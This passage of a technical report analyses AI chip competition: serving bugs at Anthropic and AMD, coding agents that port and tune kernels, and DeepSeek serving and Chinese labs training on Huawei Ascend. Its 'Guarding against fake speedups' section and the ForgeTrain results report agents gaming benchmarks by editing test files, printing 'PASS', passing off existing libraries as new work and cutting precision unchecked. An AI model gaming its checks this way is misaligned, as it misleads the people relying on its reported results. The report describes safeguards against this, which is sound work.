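The last fault was in how the software chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks at random from the most likely ones. Claude is spread over many TPUs, so the software has to compare probabilities held on different chips. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. This happened because the model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but Google's compiler, XLA, had converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster.

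Using different numerical precision in two consecutive steps could remove the best token. Suppose one step works in 32 bits and calculates the highest probability as 0.4005. The next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it works in 16 bits, where the same token's probability rounds to 0.4004, so the best token is discarded.

Anthropic's engineers put in a workaround, then replaced it in late August 2025 with what they thought was a proper fix. Removing the workaround exposed a worse bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, and the same code worked correctly on ordinary processors. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which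 was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's usual tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Rare faults are also hard to see in a test score. If a model normally gets 94% on a test of 1,300 questions, chance alone moves the result by about 0.7 points. A fault that ruined one answer in a hundred would lower the score by 0.9 points. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

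The report doesn't give fault rates by kind of chip, so it can't show that TPUs are less reliable than Nvidia's GPUs. But every extra platform brings another compiler with its own bugs. Anthropic also had direct help from the engineers who write the XLA compiler, which a small TPU customer may not get.

### Wrong answers on AMD's chips

Some faults on AMD's chips were much larger. Until March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scored near zero on GSM8K when engineers combined disaggregated serving with data-parallel attention, in which each chip handles the attention step for its own share of the requests. Without data-parallel attention, it scored over 95%. Shan and colleagues report that engineers have fixed this fault.

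Another reported fault was still open in July. When its experts were spread over several chips, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 94% at every load tested except 64 simultaneous requests, where it scored about 80%. An earlier version of the fault produced fluent text that was always wrong. Engineers traced it to a kernel that added results to memory without clearing it first, and fixed the kernel in June. AMD attributes the remaining drop to rare rounding problems at that batch size and declined to prioritize a fix.

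An operator who measured only speed would miss both faults. At 80% accuracy, each correct answer costs nearly 18% more than at 94%, and the effect would probably be larger for a coding agent that takes dozens of steps. Cost comparisons should therefore pair cost per token with an accuracy score from the same configuration and load.

### Agents that port and tune software

All this work used to require scarce specialists. AI coding agents can now do much of it, so some people argue that CUDA will soon stop protecting Nvidia from competitors.

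The best-known example is Anthropic's port to AMD's chips, which Tom Brown carried out with Claude in a weekend. That is very fast for a production system, but there are no published figures for the ported system's speed or accuracy, so the example mainly shows that agents can complete the first stage of a port quickly.

The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* reports a similar claim from Jeremy Nixon, whose startup Infinity used agents to build CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about ten hours. SemiAnalysis's benchmark team of two or three engineers routinely gives an agent a new model's recipe and access to the chips. The agent runs the tests, finds the causes of errors and often fixes them. Shan and colleagues write that a team that small could not have done this three to six months earlier. They think agents help AMD in particular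 because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an agent can read and change them.

AMD has its own agent, GEAK, for making kernels faster. The original version wrote Triton kernels from text descriptions (*Geak*, 2025). By 2026 it also tuned existing kernels, working with a program called Hyperloom. Hyperloom measures where a serving system spends its time, sends the slowest kernels to agents, and accepts a new kernel only if it makes the whole system faster.

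In one case on the MI355X, GEAK rewrote a kernel used in decode and made the whole system 21.8% faster. The old kernel must have taken at least 18% of the running time, because otherwise even removing it entirely would have gained less. GEAK did much worse on the kernels that multiply matrices for the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, speeding them up by at most about 1.1 times. If those kernels took 40% of the running time, a 1.1-fold gain would make the whole system only about 4% faster. This limit matters more than the 21.8% gain because most leading open models now use mixtures of experts.

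### Guarding against fake speedups

An agent told to make a kernel faster may instead manipulate the test to show a higher speed, so AMD had to add several safeguards. One mode of GEAK discards any changes the agent makes to the test files. Another AMD tool checks for code that just prints "PASS". It also bans calls to certain existing libraries, because an agent could otherwise call AMD's fast routine and present it as new work.

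Gao and colleagues mention that some kernels passed an older benchmark without computing anything, because their output occupied memory that still held the correct answer from the reference program. For their own tests, they forbid agents from storing old answers or tampering with the clock, and they keep 80 test cases secret for every 20 they publish.

In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) check for the same kind of cheating by running the agent's program, replacing its kernel with one that does nothing, and running it again. If the output is the same, the kernel did not compute it. They also inspect the hardware's record of what ran, but only on Nvidia's chips, because the other platforms they tested lacked an equivalent tool. Cheating is therefore harder to catch on the other chips, whose software most needs the agents' help.

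### Kernels for less common chips

Zang and colleagues asked agents to write Triton kernels for 110 standard PyTorch operations on six platforms. The table gives results for two agents: Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, and AutoKernel, a specialised kernel agent, with the Chinese model GLM-5.0. Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar are Chinese chip companies, and two vendors are anonymous. Speeds are measured relative to the platform's existing version of each operation, and only for kernels that worked.

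| Platform | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed | AutoKernel: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% |
| Iluvatar | 83% | 0.83 | 25% |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% |

Claude Code wrote correct kernels almost as often for the other chips as for Nvidia's, and sometimes more often. This is good evidence that a strong general agent can work on hardware it has seldom seen. But it used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the other chips, and its kernels on Platform A ran at less than a fifth of the speed of existing kernels. AutoKernel's results dropped much more than Claude Code's on non-Nvidia chips. Some failures came from the vendors' tools rather than the agents, such as compilers freezing or crashing on Iluvatar's chips.

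The 110 operations are also easier than those a serving engine depends on. On Nvidia's chips, Claude Code succeeded with 92% of the 110 but only 68% of 50 operations from vLLM, a serving engine. Newer models would probably do better on both.

*AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested in November how well AI agents could improve a vendor's existing kernels on Huawei's Ascend chips. About 70% of the combinations of model and agent software achieved an average speedup below 1.2 times on 17 relatively simple kernels. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did much better, speeding up all 17 and more than doubling the speed of seven. The agent software mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.6 averaged a speedup of 1.69 times in OpenAI's Codex but only 1.05 times in Claude Code.

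Those gains are for single kernels. One example kernel from *AscendGYM* takes 8.77% of the computing time in a small model, so doubling its speed would make the whole model less than 5% faster. Results for the hardest kernels, including complex kinds of attention, are still to come.

Kernel agents may improve with more examples to learn from. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *AMDKernelVault* that existing agents are built largely around CUDA. In response, AMD published more than 62,000 kernels in HIP, its counterpart to the CUDA language, and nearly 40,000 in Triton.

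### Building a whole training framework

In *ForgeTrain*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the larger job of building software, starting from an empty folder, to train one particular model on one kind of chip. The agents did this five times for Nvidia's H100 and twice for Huawei's Ascend 910, without human intervention once the work had started.

The agents' method addresses silent errors. The agents first run an established training framework and record its intermediate results, such as gradients, which determine how each parameter changes. The new software must reproduce every recorded number bit for bit. After that, the agents may rearrange calculations to make them faster, as long as the model still learns equally well. They cannot change the test scripts.

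All seven versions beat the established frameworks, with relative gains in model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 4.7% to 33.2%. When He and colleagues removed all the checks, an agent made training faster by storing part of the calculation less precisely, without showing that the model would learn equally well. When they kept the performance targets but removed the quality criterion, another agent avoided changing the arithmetic, and MFU stopped rising at about 37%, compared with 46.1% under the full system.

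The trained models scored about the same as before on average, but their results on individual tests varied. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained partly on Ascend chips, averaged 38.2% on eight tests instead of 38.9%. It scored more than four points lower on GSM8K and 3.5 points higher on a programming test. There was only one run of each, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

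ForgeTrain started from a framework that already worked on each chip, so it isn't evidence that agents could build a training system for a chip with no working framework. The largest model had 16 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nobody has tested how well the new software works after the model or chip changes.

### Nvidia has the same agents

Nvidia also uses coding agents to develop CUDA, so rivals gain on it only if agents help them more. He et al. provide a rare direct comparison because they built software for the same 1-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) rose from 48.5% to 50.8% on the H100 and from 40.2% to 46.4% on the Ascend, which cut Nvidia's relative lead from 21% to 9%. This is only one small model, but it makes sense that agents would help more where human engineers had done less tuning.

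People selling rival software disagree about how far this will go. The Next Web quotes Marshall Choy of the chip startup Rebellions as saying that CUDA "is no longer a factor" in inference. Chris Lattner, whose company Modular makes software that runs on several vendors' chips, called the excitement about agents "very overblown", because writing code is a small part of the job and tuning it for production is the hard part. Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software startup to Nvidia, expects verification to become the bottleneck. The faults at Anthropic and AMD support Xu's view, because finding and explaining the errors was harder than writing the code.

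Shan and colleagues argue that Nvidia's advantage has moved from kernels to systems of many chips, where disaggregated serving, wide expert parallelism and cache transfers all have to work together. Agents can help with this work too. AMD started late on disaggregated serving but had a working recipe for MiniMax-M3 the day the model came out.

Testing many-chip software takes many chips, however, and AMD's developers are already short of them. An agent can check a kernel on one chip, but it needs 16 to check a configuration that spreads a model over 16. The 2,000 chips that AMD added in July would be enough for only 125 such agents at a time, and one engineer may run dozens. Coding agents may therefore even increase Nvidia's advantage until AMD provides more chips.

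Whether a second kind of chip saves a buyer money still depends on how many chips the buyer uses. Suppose maintaining a second version of the software costs $20 million a year, including engineers and test hardware. A company using 100,000 chips at $1.50 an hour each spends $1.3 billion a year on them, so a 10% saving would cover the maintenance more than six times over. A company using 1,000 chips spends $13 million a year, so agents would have to cut the maintenance cost below $1.3 million for a 10% saving to exceed it.

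## Serving DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend

DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory behind the open V4 models, serves them on Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend accelerators. It has far less choice of chips than Anthropic, which can choose among four American suppliers. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (金角财经, 2026) reports that Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it could hardly offer a competitive data-centre chip that both Washington and Beijing would approve. An Ascend chip can therefore be worth using in China even if an Nvidia chip would produce cheaper tokens elsewhere.

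DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend. Huawei announced that its newest systems, built on the Ascend 950, would support V4. By December those systems were handling substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash, a newer version of DeepSeek's smaller model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek published the code that runs the service, along with some of the most detailed figures yet on a Chinese chip serving customers.

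### Three chips and two kinds of memory

Huawei's main chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. The 950 comes in two versions, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. Epoch AI gives most of these specifications:

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Peak four-bit operations per second | not supported | 2,000 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |

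The two 950s use the same computing silicon but different memory. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory found in phones, which is slower than HBM but much easier for Huawei to get. Slow memory limits prefill less than decode, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

The 950PR can do 1,250 four-bit operations for each byte it fetches from memory, compared with 500 for the 950DT and nearly 1,700 for the B300. The 950DT therefore leaves the smallest share of its computing capacity idle when memory bandwidth is the limit.

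The 950's computing dies are also smaller than the 910C's, at roughly 400 square millimetres instead of 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to get more working chips from a less mature factory. The smaller dies make the chip weaker. In 8-bit arithmetic, a 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

The 950 does have one advantage over the 910C, in that it runs DeepSeek's models directly in FP8, the number format they use. The 910C has no circuits for FP8, so engineers had to convert the models to an 8-bit integer format, INT8, and check that the answers were still good.

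### Making up for weak chips with large systems

Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks into one scale-up domain, with over five times as many chips as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. Their combined memory bandwidth is about 1,230 terabytes a second, twice the NVL72's. The system is also large enough for very wide expert parallelism.

Huawei's 2025 paper on serving with CloudMatrix384 reports results for DeepSeek-R1 in INT8. Each 910C processed 6,688 tokens a second in prefill. In decode, it produced 1,943 tokens a second with less than 50 milliseconds between a user's tokens, which gives each user at least 20 tokens a second. With the limit cut to 15 milliseconds, decode throughput fell to 538 tokens a second per chip. Since users got their answers about 3.3 times faster but each chip's output fell by a factor of 3.6, a cost estimate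 based on 1,943 tokens a second would be far too low for a fast service.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can join up to 8,192 Ascend cards. DeepSeek uses much smaller groups for serving, with prefill on ordinary eight-chip machines and decode on systems of 64 to 128 chips, according to 卜's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*. In DeepSeek's tests, spreading the experts over 64 chips beat spreading them over eight at every load. But its engineers warn that once memory bandwidth stops being the limit, a wider spread only adds communication and waiting. Joining 8,192 chips may be useful for training, but it doesn't make a model like V4.1 Flash cheaper to serve than joining 128 does.

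### CANN and DeepSeek's own libraries

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, includes the compiler, ready-made kernels and communication routines for Ascend chips. Epoch AI considers it far less mature than CUDA, so it expects Ascend chips to reach a smaller share of their peak speed. The AscendGYM tests support this view, because an AI agent achieved large speedups in them and well-tuned kernels would have left less room for improvement.

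DeepSeek didn't wait for Huawei to close this gap. In September 2026 it released six components for the Ascend 950, each matching a tool it had already published for Nvidia's chips, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*. They include versions of:

- TileLang, a language for writing kernels
- DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices
- FlashMLA, which carries out the attention step
- DeepEP, which sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts

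金角财经 reports that developers can use the same Python interface on both companies' hardware. They no longer have to write different programs for each, although the kernels those programs call still differ.

The results are good for the steps DeepSeek cares about. By late November, FlashMLA's prefill kernel used 98.5% of the Ascend's arithmetic capacity and its decode kernel 86.1%. Communication among 8 to 32 chips reached 90–95% of the hardware's limit. These figures are so high that further tuning of these kernels can't gain much. On prefill, FlashMLA reaches 425 trillion operations a second on the Ascend 950 and 1,350 trillion on Nvidia's B200, and most of that difference now comes from the hardware.

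On 20 October DeepSeek open-sourced DeepInfer, the serving framework that sits above these libraries and runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026)). The production code for Ascend followed on 1 December. This code prepares the next batch on the CPU while the Ascend chip works on the current one, so the chip is idle for less time.

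Other companies can't yet copy the whole service. In 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese industry institute, says DeepSeek has not fully released its distributed KV cache, its software for coordinating prefill and decode, or its load balancing between copies of the model. A company can also use vLLM, whose *DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains how to run the larger V4 model on Ascend with four-bit parameters. A company with a different model would have to find out for itself which parts of CANN are fast.

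### Two hours of real traffic

DeepSeek's December figures come from a 128-chip Ascend 950DT system that served V4.1 Flash between 4 and 6 p.m. on 1 December. DeepSeek compared it with an unnamed competing product, which 赵 infers was Nvidia's B200 or GB200 because DeepInfer's listed hardware requirements are the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips. The throughput figures below come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026), and the last column is calculated by division.

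| | Ascend 950DT | Competing chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens per second per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 | 3.0 |
| Decode, tokens per second per chip | 7,409 | 17,840 | 2.4 |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | |
| Revenue per chip-hour | ¥117.9 | ¥318.1 | 2.7 |

The service was fast enough for a demanding customer. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, yet half of the Ascend users waited no more than 277 milliseconds for the first token, and 90% waited no more than 459. Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. The Ascend 950DT therefore meets the basic requirement of running a current model for real users.

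The economic figures are less solid. According to 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026), DeepSeek calculated the revenue from its off-peak prices. It also assumed that the chips were 80% loaded. At peak prices, which applied during those two hours, the same throughput would have brought in ¥235.8. The test covered one model on one type of system, and nobody outside DeepSeek has repeated it. DeepSeek also ran both stages on the 950DT, so the test doesn't show how well Huawei's cheaper 950PR handles prefill.

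### How many Ascends replace one Nvidia chip

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered questions from investors, and a transcript leaked. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) tested this four-to-one ratio with their own model of the hardware.

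Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated that 16,000 Ascends could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, the larger model, or about 190 to 300 million per chip, after allowing for downtime and uneven demand. On the InferenceX benchmark, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s had a capacity of 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. By these figures, it takes 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends to match one GB300. The Nvidia test used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia's chips, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham settled on a range of three to five. For the 950DT alone, their model gives 2.9 to 3.3 per GB300.

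DeepSeek's published charts allow a more direct check. In 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a columnist estimated decode throughput by eye from the charts for the Ascend 950DT and the B200 in the same configuration, with the model's experts spread over 64 chips. The last two columns show each chip's throughput divided by the number of requests.

| Requests per chip | Ascend, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend, per user | B200, per user |
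|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 294 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 39 | 108 |

The Ascend reaches 93% of the B200's throughput with eight requests on each chip, but 36% with 256. The columnist concludes that the gap depends on how many users the chips serve, and that software can almost close it at light loads.

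That conclusion compares the chips at the same number of users instead of the same speed per user. At 64 requests, the Ascend gives each user 131 tokens a second, or 8,400 in total. The B200 slows to that speed only at around 200 requests, where it would produce about 26,000 tokens a second, 3.1 times as many. The ratio is also about 3.1 at 213 tokens a second per user. At the Ascend's fastest setting, where it serves eight users, a B200 could serve some 23 at the same speed, a ratio of about 2.8. One B200 therefore replaces roughly three Ascend 950DTs across the range, and the 93% figure mostly reflects an underused B200.

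The production ratio of 2.4 for decode may make the Ascend look better than it is for the same reason. The competing chip's 17,840 tokens a second almost exactly matches the chart's figure for a B200 with 64 requests. If that was the setting, each user received about 280 tokens a second, twice as many as each Ascend user.

Liang's ratio therefore looks slightly pessimistic for the 950DT. At three to one, 16,000 of them would equal about 5,300 B200s in serving. The ratio could easily be right for a fleet that includes 910Cs or 950PRs, and it isn't clear from the transcript which chips DeepSeek was getting. It doesn't apply to training, where Nvidia's lead is much larger.

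Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, so the three 950DTs needed to replace one GB300 would together draw about the same power. The older 910C uses roughly three times as much energy per token as the 950DT. These figures are modelled, but if they are right, power is not a serious obstacle to serving models on the newest Ascends. The extra chips still need more network equipment and rack space.

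Two other widely quoted numbers that seem to put Huawei ahead don't compare its chips with Nvidia's H100. The speedup of 1.5 to 1.73 times in DeepSeek's technical report on V4 compares kernels that fuse calculation and communication into one operation with kernels that keep them separate, on the same chips. Huawei's 2.87-fold lead is over Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules, leaving it with about 15% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed. A chip 2.87 times as fast as the H20 would have about 43% of the H100's speed, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of about half.

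### What the chips cost

Huawei publishes no price for the 950DT. If it costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumed, and a B300 costs $40,000, the 950DT provides 0.10 trillion four-bit operations a second per dollar and the B300 provides 0.34 trillion. The two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei therefore has the best chance of competing on cost in decode, which depends mostly on bandwidth.

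Prices have since risen. In September Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than ¥250,000 ($37,255), 20–50% more than it had quoted two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* lists the 950PR at more than ¥80,000 and the 910C at more than ¥110,000. The table shows what $1 million would buy at these prices and the same exchange rate.

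| Chip and price | Number of chips | Peak four-bit petaflops | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 25 | 338 | 200 TB/s |
| 950DT at $20,000 | 50 | 100 | 200 TB/s |
| 950DT at $37,255 | 27 | 54 | 107 TB/s |
| 950PR at $11,900 | 84 | 168 | 134 TB/s |
| 910C at $16,400 | 61 | not supported | 195 TB/s |

At the September price, the 950DT no longer matches the B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar. It offers a little over half as much bandwidth per dollar and less than a sixth of the arithmetic. It still compares better on decode than on prefill, but it is behind the B300 on both. The 950PR does surprisingly well, with more bandwidth and arithmetic per dollar than the 950DT. But its slow memory would limit how quickly it could answer each user, and an operator would have to buy, house and connect three times as many chips. The 910C almost matches the B300 on bandwidth per dollar,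 but its high energy use and lack of FP8 offset some of that benefit.

Real serving is never limited by memory bandwidth alone, so measured throughput is a better basis for comparing costs. If it takes three 950DTs to replace one B200, the three cost about $112,000 at the September price, or $60,000 at Epoch AI's figure of $20,000 each. Nvidia's B300, which is more powerful than the B200, costs around $40,000. A buyer outside China with access to both companies' chips would therefore probably generate tokens more cheaply on Nvidia's.

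*DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) reports that DeepSeek earns 37.1% as much revenue per hour from an Ascend as from the competing chip, so the Ascend is the better investment if its full hourly cost is less than 37.1% of the other chip's. The article then relies on the general belief that Chinese chips are cheaper. They are cheaper than Nvidia's, but the 950DT's full hourly cost would have to be almost two-thirds lower, and its reported card price is only 7% below the one Epoch AI uses for the B300.

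The Ascend may compare better inside China, where Nvidia's chips are hard to get. 中财网's brief *DeepSeek开源昇腾代码 国产算力迈入经济性时代* (2026) gives monthly rents of ¥90,000 for a 950DT machine and ¥335,000 for a B200 machine. If both machines hold the same number of chips, the Ascend costs 27% as much to rent, which is below the 37.1% threshold. If each holds eight, a B200 chip would cost about $8.50 an hour, roughly five times the $1.73 that the Ironwood test implies for a large owner elsewhere. A scarcity premium of that size could make the Ascend cheaper to use despite being less efficient. But these rents are weak evidence, because the brief doesn't give the number of chips and wrongly counts DeepSeek's revenue as a cost.

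### Cheap tokens from expensive chips

Reusing earlier computation explains DeepSeek's very low prices better than cheap chips do. In the December measurement, 97.2% of input tokens repeated text that the system had already processed. DeepSeek charges ¥0.02 per million for these tokens and ¥1 per million for new ones.

At full load, an Ascend can process about 94 million new input tokens an hour, which would earn ¥94. If only 2.8% of the tokens are new, the same amount of calculation covers 3.35 billion tokens, or 35.7 times as many. The average price falls to less than ¥0.05 per million, but the chip now earns ¥159 from input. DeepSeek can cut the average price by a factor of 21 and still earn 70% more per chip. (大G看科技 also divides the whole ¥118 between old and new input, but customers pay for output as well, so that part of the calculation can't be right.)

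This much reuse requires a large storage system as well as good accelerators. 卜 reports that DeepSeek keeps most of the KV cache in a distributed file system of about 100 pebibytes, for three days for agents and seven for chatbots. DeepSeek keeps another part, which covers only the most recent tokens, in the machines' own memory for about three minutes. If that part is gone when a user returns, the system recomputes only the last 128 tokens instead of the whole conversation. These methods also work on Nvidia's chips, so the price of an Ascend can't be inferred from the savings.

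The revenue figures suggest that DeepSeek could keep its prices low even with expensive chips. A 950DT bought for ¥250,000 and used for four years costs about ¥7 an hour, before electricity, housing and financing. If those raised the total to ¥21, it would still be less than a fifth of the ¥118 in revenue that DeepSeek calculates for each chip-hour. The rest has to cover idle time, storage, staff and the development of new models. But the chip is such a small part of the price that even doubling its cost would not necessarily raise what customers pay.

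Scarcity can also keep prices high. DeepSeek has said that a shortage of high-end chips limits its V4 Pro service, and it expects to cut the model's price sharply once Ascend 950 systems arrive in large numbers, according to 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). Citing Bloomberg, the same article reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference. If three 950DTs do the serving work of one B200, 160,000 would match about 53,000 B200s. Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them all.

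## Training large models on Chinese chips

DeepSeek serves V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips but trained it on Nvidia's, according to press reports cited in 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). Other Chinese companies have trained large models on Chinese chips. The largest of these models is LongCat-2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. Meituan used over 50,000 chips to train it, but it isn't as good as the leading models.

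### Why training is harder than serving

When a serving machine fails, a router can send its users' requests to another one. In training, thousands of machines work together on the same model. At each step, every chip processes some text and calculates how the parameters should change, and the chips must combine their results before any of them can start the next step. The job therefore runs only as fast as its slowest chip, and a broken chip stops it until the software replaces that chip and reloads a saved copy of the model.

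Failures add up quickly in a large cluster. If each chip breaks down once every five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 chips has about 27 breakdowns a day. If each breakdown sets training back ten minutes, the cluster loses 19% of its time, and that rises to 38% at twenty minutes.

Training also takes far more memory than serving users. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 0.8 terabytes when served at four bits per parameter. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also stores the latest adjustment to each parameter and running averages of earlier ones. The total is 25.6 terabytes, which would fill 400 chips with 64 gigabytes each. Engineers therefore have to split the model across many chips, and each split adds communication between them.

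*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, measured this overhead during further training of DeepSeek V4 Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. With the standard open-source recipe, communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. Nearly half of that communication time went to combining partial results and sharing parameter updates, and another 37% went to passing data between groups of chips that held successive layers of the model. Sending tokens to their experts took only 14.5% because the Huawei system has fast links.

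The model's attention step was also slow, taking about a quarter of the remaining time, mostly because the arithmetic units were idle while the chips collected scattered pieces of data. The team divided the work differently and rewrote the slowest kernels, which almost tripled the chips' useful work, raising model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 11.67% to 34.22%.

### Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE

Huawei had already shown in May 2025 that its chips could train a large mixture-of-experts model. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active for each token. The first version of Huawei's training software reached an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascend chips. The improved version reached 30.0% on about 6,000 chips, and throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens a second.

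Huawei reports the effect of each change relative to the starting point. Converted to MFU, the gains are:

| Change | MFU after adding it |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Storing intermediate results more selectively | 21.9% |
| Communicating and calculating at the same time | 24.3% |
| Removing delays caused by the servers' ordinary processors | 28.2% |
| Merging small steps into larger kernels | 30.0% |

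The first change saved memory. Each chip has to keep intermediate results until it calculates the parameter changes, but it doesn't have room for all of them. Engineers usually discard the results for a whole layer and recalculate them later. Huawei's engineers discarded only large results that took little computation to recalculate, and moved some others to the servers' main memory.

The second change let the chips process one batch of text while data for another moved between them, so 95% of the communication time overlapped with computation.

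The largest gain, almost four percentage points, came mostly from reducing delays caused by the ordinary processors in each server that send the Ascend chips their instructions. These processors sometimes couldn't keep up. Different servers stalled at different moments, and each stall held up the whole cluster. Huawei reduced the number of points at which the machines had to wait for each other and assigned fixed processor cores to the work.

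Huawei also designed the model to suit the chip. Its engineers simulated about 10,000 designs and chose one with 61 layers, which in the simulation trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical model with 66. They favoured dimensions divisible by 16 because an Ascend multiplies matrices in 16-by-16 blocks. A developer with a different model should therefore expect less than 30% at first, as the Shenzhen team's 11.67% suggests.

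In Huawei's tests, Pangu Ultra MoE performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1, a strong model from January 2025. As with Gemini on Google's TPUs, the result doesn't show that other companies could do the same. The cluster was small by 2026 standards. At 1.46 million tokens a second, it would need about nine months to process the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan later used for LongCat-2.0.

### DeepSeek returns to Nvidia

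DeepSeek tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run, so it went back to Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

DeepSeek has some of the best engineers in China for this work, so its failure is strong evidence that Huawei's software was in poor shape at the time. Epoch AI cites it as an example of how difficult CANN, Huawei's software stack, is to use. The failure doesn't show that the chips could never have done the job. DeepSeek was trying to keep up with the best models in the world and already had years of software for Nvidia's chips, so each month spent fixing Ascend problems would have put it further behind.

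iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition, spent longer on the problem and got much more help. It began working with Huawei in 2023. 数智前线 reports that Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, and that more than a thousand engineers worked at iFlytek's headquarters at its peak. iFlytek has since trained all its Spark models on Ascend chips. Huawei can't offer that much help to every customer.

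### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan also started working with Chinese chips in 2023. LongCat-2.0, its first model with over a trillion parameters, is the largest that any company has trained on Chinese chips, according to *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token, ranging from 33 to 56 billion depending on the difficulty of the text. Meituan trained it from scratch on more than 35 trillion tokens, using over 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

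Meituan hasn't named the chip, but it is almost certainly one of Huawei's. 数智前线 reports that it was an Ascend, and Meituan's release mentions HCCL, Huawei's library for communication between chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think it was similar to the Ascend 910B, because Meituan said each accelerator had less than 80 gigabytes of memory and the newer 910C has 128. But XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says many people infer it was the 910C, which has two dies with 64 gigabytes each. Meituan may have been describing a single die. Its chips were also in groups of up to 48 machines. At eight chips per machine, the largest groups had 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which uses the 910C.

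The amount of computation follows from the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

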